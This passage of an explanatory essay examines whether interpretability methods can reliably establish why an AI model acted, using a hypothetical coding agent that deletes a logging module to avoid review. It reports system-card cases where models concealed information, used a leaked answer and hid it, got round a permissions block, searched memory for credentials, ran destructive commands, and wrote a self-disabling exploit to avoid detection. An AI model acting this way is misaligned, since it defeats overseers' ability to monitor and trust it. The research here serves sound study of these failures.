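2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
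4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to reject perfunctory ones. Incident reports have no peer reviewers, so a regulator or outside expert would have to do this.

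The incident report on the deleted logging module would have to name the replacement value and give the results for any others the investigators tried. It would also have to say whether they chose the surveillance pattern before the replays or found it by searching for something that stopped the deletion. A reader could then see that replacing the pattern with zero cut the deletions from 30 to 2, while replacing it with the value for a cache cut them only to 22.

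## Whether two analysts would report the same mechanism

Suppose two interpretability teams receive the same preserved copy of the coding agent's model, the same session log and the same software. One team reports that attention heads in the late layers turned the surveillance pattern into a delete command. The other reports that the early layers had already classified the logging module as dead code, which led to the command. Both teams are competent, and both used settings that other researchers have published. A regulator who received only one report would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

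Ladkin's two analysts disagree harmlessly, since they accept the same facts and name different root causes because they follow different stopping rules. These two teams disagree about the facts themselves. Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity*, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." A developer that writes its own report could also pick the settings that give a convenient answer, perhaps without realising.

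*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which peer reviewers accepted contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. Neural networks had learned to combine two shuffles of a set of objects into the single shuffle with the same effect. Chughtai and colleagues published one explanation, and Stander and colleagues published another in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). In Stander's explanation, each neuron corresponds to a group of possible answers, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel out when the right answer is in its group. When they don't cancel, the neuron makes the network more confident in the answers outside the group.

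A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), pointed out gaps in this second account. Many sets of weights would make the inputs cancel at the right moments, but some of them would make the network perform badly. The account also left out a constant term that the networks contain. According to Lan and colleagues, the third paper showed that both explanations were partly correct but had been impossible to compare because their experimental methods differed. These networks had a single hidden layer, and an incident team would have to resolve a similar dispute about a model with dozens of layers before its final report was due.

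Two analysts can report different mechanisms for three reasons. First, several explanations may fit the model equally well, so more evidence of the same kind would not distinguish between them. This problem is called non-identifiability. Second, estimates may vary with the examples each analyst used, although a larger sample would reduce this variation. Third, the result may depend on settings the analyst chooses, such as the replacement value in an ablation.

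### Explanations that fit equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then accept either. These two algorithms always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

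The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers listed every possible circuit in it and kept those that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could consistently represent. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's output. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total. An analyst who had tested only one algorithm could have reported a perfect score without learning that the other also fit.

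As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method. These figures are undercounts because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30 percent of the network.

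It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, up to about four gates, so a model that uses the same neurons for many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But 3,209 valid circuits were found in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. This is weak evidence about scale because those layers were only three neurons wide.

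Allowing more complicated interpretations makes the problem worse. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even an untrained network to an algorithm the researcher chooses.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, several can be equally good.

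If two analysts report different mechanisms, the difference matters to an incident report when it would lead to different actions. If every explanation of the deletion implies that suppressing the surveillance pattern would have prevented it, the report can say so without specifying which algorithm the model used. But if one explanation is that the model recognised a monitor and another is that it recognised unused code, the repairs would differ, and California's law may treat the two cases differently. Choosing the simplest explanation would not resolve the disagreement, because simplicity did not single out one explanation even in the XOR networks.

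### A different sample of prompts

For one prompt and one replacement value, the effect of a connection inside a model is a definite number that anyone can compute. Circuits usually describe what a model does in general, so analysts average these effects over a sample of prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuit depends on the sample.

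In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. Computing exact effects takes too much computation for most models, so analysts commonly use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients without running every intervention. With these estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the average is a poor guide to a connection's effect on any one prompt.

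The researchers then made 100 new samples by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, and used each sample to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would get about this score if they shared 72.

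Overlap was higher when the researchers generated new prompts of the same kind (0.790) or paraphrased the existing ones (0.799). Resampling the old prompts probably lowered overlap more because drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 percent of them, so each circuit depends on fewer distinct examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling with replacement is above 0.8.

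Changing the method produced much lower overlap. On a task about comparing years, in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with a consensus circuit was 0.086. On the name task, another combination scored 0.071. But these circuits were tiny. The first pair had 10 and 28 connections and shared three, and the second had nine and six and shared one. The circuits for the name task also disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of examples, so a careful analyst would have rejected them before comparing them.

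An investigator who asks only what happened in one session avoids the sampling problem, because the effects in that session are fixed once the investigator chooses the replacement. The problem returns when the investigator describes what the model tends to do, which is necessary for recommending a way to prevent the next deletion.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

Mahale asked how much the choice of settings could change what a company tells a regulator. The test case was again GPT-2 small and the name task. Mahale fixed and published the plan before running the main experiment, and took the options for each setting from published software.

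| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to search for a circuit | 7 |
| Method of replacing an ablated activation | 7 |
| Type of altered text that supplies the replacement | 4 |
| Measure used to evaluate the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed that selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the replacement methods don't use altered text, so there are 2 + (5 × 4) = 22 combinations of replacement and text, and 18,480 combinations of all seven choices. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed, which reduced the total to 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

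A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic. Each statement gave the part of the model where most of the circuit lay and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The shares of the nine possible statements were:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
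|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common statement places the behaviour in the early layers (41.1 percent of the results), and the second most common places it in the late layers (28.5 percent).

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses chosen at random produce different statements. If *n*ᶜ analyses produce statement *c*, and there are *N* analyses in total, the flip rate is

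*F* = 1 − Σᶜ *n*ᶜ(*n*ᶜ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. For example, if five of ten analysts say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle", the flip rate is

1 − (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 0.69

For the 7,561 results it was 73.2 percent. The highest possible value with nine statements is about 89 percent.

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when a company may file a statement. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and calculates the modal share, which is the share held by the commonest statement. The statement is acceptable at a tolerance α if

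modal share ≥ 1 − α

Mahale tried tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent, which require shares of 95, 90 and 80 percent. The observed share was 41.1 percent, below all three. Even the vaguest version, which allowed only two possible statements, fell short at 72.9 percent.

The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but it is more lenient than it looks. If 80 percent of analyses agree on one statement, two analyses will both produce it only about 64 percent of the time. Between 32 and 36 percent of pairs would disagree, depending on how the other 20 percent divide. A statement that barely passed at the loosest tolerance would therefore fail an audit, as Mahale defines it, about one time in three.

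### How much of the disagreement is about size

Requiring every analyst to evaluate circuits with the same measure lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but the rate was still 59.4 percent. Fixing any one of the other six choices left it above 70 percent. The replacement method and the altered text had the most effect on a circuit's size but much less influence on the final statement. A standards body that looked only at the circuits could therefore standardise those two choices, even though standardising the measure would do more to make the final statements agree.

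Much of the disagreement, including part of the contradiction between early and late layers, comes from how much of the model each circuit includes. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which must have been "early layers, distributed" because no other suitable statement was common enough. These circuits contain nearly a third of the model's 32,491 connections, so they hardly narrow down where the behaviour occurs. Another 2,492 circuits had only ten connections and probably produced most of the "late layers, sparse" statements.

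When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to about 27 percent, meaning that roughly this share of pairs would still name different parts of the model. This is probably the study's most useful figure for an investigator, because it isolates disagreement about where the behaviour is.

The circuits the software found were still steadier than random sets of connections. At equal size, their flip rate on the full statement was 27.5 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for the random sets. Without the adjustment for size, the random sets looked steadier, but only because large ones touch every part of the model and all produce the same statement.

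The study is also limited to one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model of a different design, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit. This happened in 0.3 percent of the analyses that used the comprehensiveness measure and 78 percent of those that used sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52 percent of the remaining results instead of the planned 25 percent.

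The study also counts every combination of settings equally, although a competent analyst would immediately reject some of the resulting circuits as too inaccurate for an incident report. The smallest circuits produced the right name in only about half of the examples, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Filtering out circuits that perform this badly might reduce the disagreement, though circuits of 1,000 or 2,000 connections also had flip rates above 50 percent.

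### A modal share is not a probability

The modal share is not the probability that a statement is true. If the software library had included ten slight variations of comprehensiveness, the shares would have changed a great deal, although nobody would have learned anything new about GPT-2. All the settings could also share a flaw and agree on a false statement, and one well-tested method could be right when most others are wrong.

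The ATSB's 66 percent standard concerns how likely a finding is to be true, so a modal share of 66 percent wouldn't meet it. To convert a modal share into that likelihood, researchers would need to know how often the settings give the right answer. They could estimate this by testing the settings on models whose mechanisms they had built themselves.

If the name-finding behaviour has a single main location, at least 52 percent of the analyses must have named the wrong one, because no location accounted for more than 47.9 percent of the results. This conclusion doesn't hold if different circuits can each give a correct account of the same computation.

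### Many circuits, one computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this happens often. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model reads five words followed by a sixth, then some unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. The rule stayed the same, but the researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. They took three samples for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits.

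The circuits looked different for rare and common words. In the largest model, the average Jaccard overlap between frequency bands was only 0.37. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared for only one. These additions improved performance on the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, which suggests that most of their effect was not specific to how rare or common the words were.

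Repeating the search under the same conditions also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. The researchers compare this to a search with several usable routes, where a small difference in the data can change which route is taken.

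They also checked that their tests could detect mechanisms that really differ. They trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

If the same is true of Mahale's circuits, the flip rate may only measure which of several equivalent circuits the software happened to select. Mahale's answer is that equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60.3 percent of the time, but they would have agreed on 59.7 percent by chance, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

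κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Two circuits with the same core mechanism could fail on unrelated examples, because a circuit's errors may come from the analysis. To test a circuit, analysts replace the activations outside it, and different replacements can disrupt the model on different prompts. Different errors are therefore weak evidence that two analysts found different mechanisms.

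Makou and colleagues' figures have a similar weakness. In the four larger models, their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. But those circuits were right about 88 to 96 percent of the time, so they would have agreed on about 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement is therefore not strong evidence of a shared computation, and their case depends much more on the transfer tests.

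The two studies also compared different sets of circuits. Makou and colleagues used one search method and, in the larger models, obtained circuits that kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that did no better than guessing. It is quite possible that good circuits from one method are mostly interchangeable, while those in a mixed collection from many methods are not.

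The obvious next step is for the two teams studying the deletion to exchange circuits. Each team could ablate the other's circuit in its own replays and check whether this prevents the deletion while the agent otherwise works normally. If both ablations prevent deletions in the same situations, the teams may have described one mechanism in two ways, and the report can leave out its exact location. If one prevents deletions when the agent is tidying code and the other when it is trying to avoid review, the teams have probably found two mechanisms. If ablating a circuit prevents deletions only in the replays used to find it, the report should not rely on that circuit.

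Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches and keeping only the connections that most of them find. They also warn that many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search rejected. This practice raised the accuracy of the core common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so two teams could give the same circuit very different scores. Lan and colleagues propose a system to expose such differences by recording which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each finding depends on.

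### What a stability guarantee covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to control some of this variation mathematically. The procedure, which works with any search method, deletes each prompt in a set with a fixed probability, searches for a circuit using those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a connection as part of the circuit if it appears in more than, say, 95 percent of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than 95 percent. It makes no decision about the remaining connections and leaves them out.

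The guarantee comes from comparing two sets of prompts that differ by one example. Whenever the random deletion removes that example, the remaining prompts are the same, so the search gives the same result. If the deletion probability is *p*, this happens in a share *p* of runs, and the difference can change a connection's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p*. With *r* differences, the limit is 1 − *p*ʳ. A connection that starts above the threshold τ keeps a majority as long as

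τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for *r* gives the number of changes the guarantee covers, rounded down:

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, which Anani and colleagues use for images, *r* is 1, so an analyst could add, remove or replace any one example. With *p* = 0.99, *r* rises to 59, but each search uses only about one example in a hundred, so the original set has to be large.

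Anani and colleagues guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, that certified decisions don't change at all. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim. For example, a search might include a connection unless one particular prompt is present. If the original set lacks that prompt, the connection appears in every run. Adding the prompt reduces its share to 60 percent when *p* is 0.6. That is still a majority, but it is below 95 percent, so the connection would drop out of the certified circuit.

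Filtering out unstable parts also improved the circuits. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58 percent fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. For a model that classifies photographs, accuracy rose from 83 to 95 percent while the circuit shrank by about half. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the unstable parts responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches. Instability was therefore sometimes a sign that the search had included something irrelevant.

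The guarantee covers only small changes to the examples. Two analysts who use different search methods or replacement values could certify circuits that contradict each other. Mahale's results suggest that these choices matter more than the choice of examples. Fixing the random seed, which determined the prompts used in the analysis, reduced the flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points, from 73.16 to 73.07 percent. Certification also does not show that a circuit is the only one that fits, or that anyone has interpreted it correctly. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

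An incident investigator also has to assemble a set of examples, because the incident supplies only one session. To certify a circuit for the deletion, the team would have to collect, say, 200 sessions that it considers similar. A guarantee with *r* = 1 would still hold if a colleague rejected one of those sessions. But a second team might choose 200 entirely different sessions, and even a guarantee with *r* = 59 would not cover that.

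## Whether readings of internal features show why a model acted

Finding a circuit takes a long time, and two teams may find different ones. Developers who need an answer within days more often look for recognisable concepts in the activations from the moment the model acted. Such a reading would have drawn attention to the surveillance pattern in the first place. Anthropic publishes long safety reports, called system cards, with its models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first of these to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, and later cards use them to explain particular cases of misbehaviour.

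### Tools that read activations

The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that involve a concept and from similar texts that don't, then looks for a direction that separates them. One way is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean(*x* with the concept) − mean(*x* without it)

As with a feature, *v* · *x* is the concept's strength in a new activation *x*. Researchers can only build a probe for a concept they thought to look for, and the probe also picks up any other difference between the two sets of texts.

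A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction and *b* is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the strengths *f* at zero, so only a few dozen features are active at any token, though there may be millions in total. A person or a language model adds labels such as "security bypass" afterwards.

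An activation oracle is a language model, usually an adapted copy of the one under study, trained to answer questions about activations. An investigator could give it the activations from the delete command and ask whether the agent was trying to avoid review. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words without being asked a question.

Both tools produce fluent text that may include invented details. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic warns that its tool of this kind, the activation verbalizer, can output invented specifics about the context. Anthropic considers a concept solidly established only if it appears consistently in the verbalizer's output, preferably at several tokens.

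### Present, believed or acted on

Suppose a feature labelled "surveillance" is active as the agent writes the delete command. An investigator might conclude any of the following:

- The activations contained information about surveillance.
- The model believed that the module was a monitor.
- The agent deleted the module because of that belief.

The reading directly supports only the claim about information, and that claim may mean very little. If the file contains comments that the module reports to a reviewer, any competent model that reads the file will represent surveillance, including one that deletes the module purely for speed. Anthropic ran into this problem when it monitored Mythos Preview's training for features related to deception and other concerns. Some features were active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction, so the company had to filter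 out those transcripts.

A claim about belief needs evidence that the model applied the concept to its own situation, for example by treating this module differently from a cache. Such a belief can matter even if it had no effect on the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realising it. The post also raises the possibility, which it attributes largely to Jack Lindsey, that one circuit could drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. The model would then "know" in some sense that the action was wrong, but that knowledge would not explain why it acted.

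To show that the belief drove the action, investigators have to change something and see whether the action still happens.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the missing news

In one test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI auditor played the user and also invented the results of the model's web searches. When the model searched for news about interpretability research, the auditor returned fake reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model knew the user would not see these results, and it wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field without mentioning them.

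Anthropic found that a feature related to prompt injection (text planted in a model's input to manipulate it) was active on the fake reports. Features labelled "ignoring prompt injections", "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active before and during the reply. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the reports as planted, that this may have influenced its decision to leave them out, and that the model represented the omission as a kind of concealment. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs, and considered that training the most likely cause.

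Researchers found separate evidence about what the model believed by having it continue the transcript as the user or as an outside analyst. In these continuations, the model often described the search results as fabricated. In 12 of 30 sampled analyses, it also mentioned that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive.

The evidence about cause is weaker, since the card reports no steering of these features. The search results really were planted, so a feature that detects planted text would have been active whether or not it affected the reply. However, Anthropic saw the same features in other transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. The model had nothing embarrassing to hide there, which counts against the more worrying explanation that it was protecting Anthropic. Suppressing the injection feature and sampling the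 reply again would have tested more directly whether the feature affected it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's investigation of Mythos Preview includes both untested readings and readings that it followed up by steering, all on early versions of the model.

| Behaviour | What the readings contained | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round a block on a dangerous permissions flag | Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation; descriptions of the request as legitimate | None reported |
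| Writing an exploit that disabled itself after use | Features for malware and concealment; the description "cleanup to avoid detection" | None reported |
| Using a leaked answer and hiding it | Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion | None reported |
| Searching a program's memory for credentials | A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" | The search became rarer with steering in either direction |
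| Running destructive commands | More positive emotion and less caution beforehand | Positive emotion raised the rate; negative emotion and caution lowered it |
| Behaviour in safety tests | Signs, mostly unspoken, that the model regarded some scenarios as tests | Suppressing these signs moderately increased misbehaviour |

How much a reading adds depends on what the transcript already shows. The model that used the leaked answer wrote in its reasoning that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so an investigator could detect the concealment without feature readings. The model that wrote the self-disabling exploit gave an innocent reason in a code comment, to keep later file comparisons clean. The readings contradicted that reason, so they would matter much more to an investigator, but Anthropic reports no intervention that tested them.

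The two tools seemed to give conflicting readings in the permissions flag case. Anthropic's explanation is that the features reflected the model getting round a check, while the verbalizer showed that the model considered this legitimate. That may well be right, but the same features would have fitted equally well if the verbalizer had described guilt.

The search for credentials shows why steering in both directions is useful. A user had asked the model to push a signed commit, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When Anthropic weakened the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model was less likely to search memory for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. The model also searched less often when Anthropic moderately strengthened the feature, because it more often refused on safety grounds.

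Anthropic suggests that a weak signal from the feature makes the model consider the risky idea, while a strong one triggers refusal. On this transcript, weakening the feature would have made the search less likely, so the feature passes a but-for test. A developer who suppressed the feature in every session might prevent some searches but also lose some refusals.

The findings on destructive commands have better support. Anthropic cut real coding sessions just before the model took a destructive action, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, and had the model continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while steering towards "paranoia" or "perfectionist" did the opposite. In sessions without steering, the same differences appeared shortly before destructive actions. The readings are consistent with the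 steering results, but both describe a tendency across sessions, not the cause of a particular deletion.

Steering experiments also need a control. When Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose modestly, but suppressing random features also raised it, though by less. The company attributed part of the increase to the disturbance itself.

Summaries leave out most of this detail. In the overview of the later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions and that interpretability analyses indicate that "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This is a claim about what the model believes, but a hurried reader could easily take it as an explanation of why the model acts recklessly.

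### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) disputes what the emotion vectors measure. Anthropic builds each vector from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel the emotion. Positive emotion preceded destructive actions in the coding sessions, but elsewhere in the same system card, a "desperation" vector rises while the model is failing at a task and falls once it finds a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. So negative emotion seems to protect against one kind of misbehaviour and encourage another.

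Peiris proposes that the model represents situations, such as being stuck or having a clear path, and that the vectors capture the part of those situations that people usually describe in emotional language. Steering towards "paranoia", an emotion, had the same effect as steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, which makes sense if both put the model into a situation that calls for care. Peiris also notes that activation of the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

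The wrong proof seems to be weak evidence, because people are also pleased with proofs they wrongly believe. "Situation" is so broad a category that it could fit almost any result. But the objection doesn't depend on the alternative being right. Steering shows that adding a certain vector makes destructive actions more frequent, but not whether the vector represents relaxation or something that tends to accompany it in stories.

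Peiris suggests reading both autoencoder features and emotion vectors on the same episodes to see whether they track the same thing. Anthropic reported features but no emotion vectors for the two cover-ups, and emotion vectors but no features for the episodes of desperation. If the concealment features were strong while the emotion vectors stayed flat, a monitor that relied on emotion vectors would miss concealment. This comparison would still involve only readings, and Peiris accepts that identifying what drives the behaviour would take interventions.

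### Predicting what would have changed the behaviour

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what would have changed it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to test three of the tools. The researchers, from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce the test cases:

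1. The system runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags an unexpected behaviour and writes a fixed yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on the behaviour. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
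4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short program and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9. It returns 2 to 11, because the function adds its second parameter to a random whole number from 0 to 9. The programmer had misleadingly named the parameters "max" and "min". The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The probability of necessity is therefore at least 25/26, or 0.96, before allowing for sampling error.

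Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the written explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.

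Another model then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These were the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

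| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools also gave no benefit on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of tool calls and tokens didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings.

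The tools did change the predictions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In one case, Gemma had explained an odd piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the autoencoder's descriptions showed the same phrase at every token of the explanation. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma copied a streamer's name from a default setting in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly dismissed the default setting as the cause.

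According to Karvonen and colleagues, the tools fail mainly because their outputs almost never state that the part of the prompt in question caused the behaviour, though they usually mention both. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in three, or 0.6 percent. Vaguer hints were common, but they mostly repeated what was already in the transcript. The predictor also tended to predict no effect more often when given the tools' outputs. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

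In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues describe two differences between their test and Anthropic's use of these tools. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas system cards cover behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Claims in system cards also tend to be about what the model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour.

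They add that even claims about what a model believed often imply a counterfactual. For example, the claim that a model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have attempted a bypass it considered illegitimate. They advise treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive, and ideally checking them with interventions. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare results from the tools with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

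The test favours the transcript, because every cause in it is something in the prompt. The same kinds of tools have helped in "auditing games", where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to find it. In these games, the quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is missing from the text. A surveillance feature would therefore be more informative if nothing in the code base identified the deleted module as a monitor.

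Another defence of the tools is that they can provide explanations that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had provided such an explanation, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least six of ten attempts for each case.

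Better tools may be possible. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares ways of detecting problems such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. Activation oracles had an average AUROC of 0.796, below the 0.828 of an outside model that read the transcript. The best result, 0.907, came from an "observer", a separate role trained within the same model to answer questions about its behaviour. Two larger models with the same training scored below 0.7, which suggests that access to the model's own computation helped. But they scored lower than even the outside reader, which had no such training, so they may just have been poor monitors. Karvonen and colleagues made similar comparisons on CHIVE data and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

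### Features that change behaviour

Some features do control what a model does. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change responsible. (This is an OpenAI team, not the one that found the name-copying circuit in GPT-2.)

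The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They took about 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they labelled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering strength in both directions so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

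The feature's increase also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It was noticeable when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for insecure code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the misalignment rate was between 17 and 28 percent, depending on the training data, and weakening one feature reduced it to about 1 percent. If the steering did not make answers harmless in some other way, the earlier formula implies that at least 94 percent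 of the misaligned answers depended on that feature, well above the ATSB's 66 percent.

In Qwen and Gemma 2, weakening the features that had induced the most misalignment did not reliably correct the fine-tuned models across all types of training data. Although those features could induce misalignment, they were apparently not what had caused it in these models.

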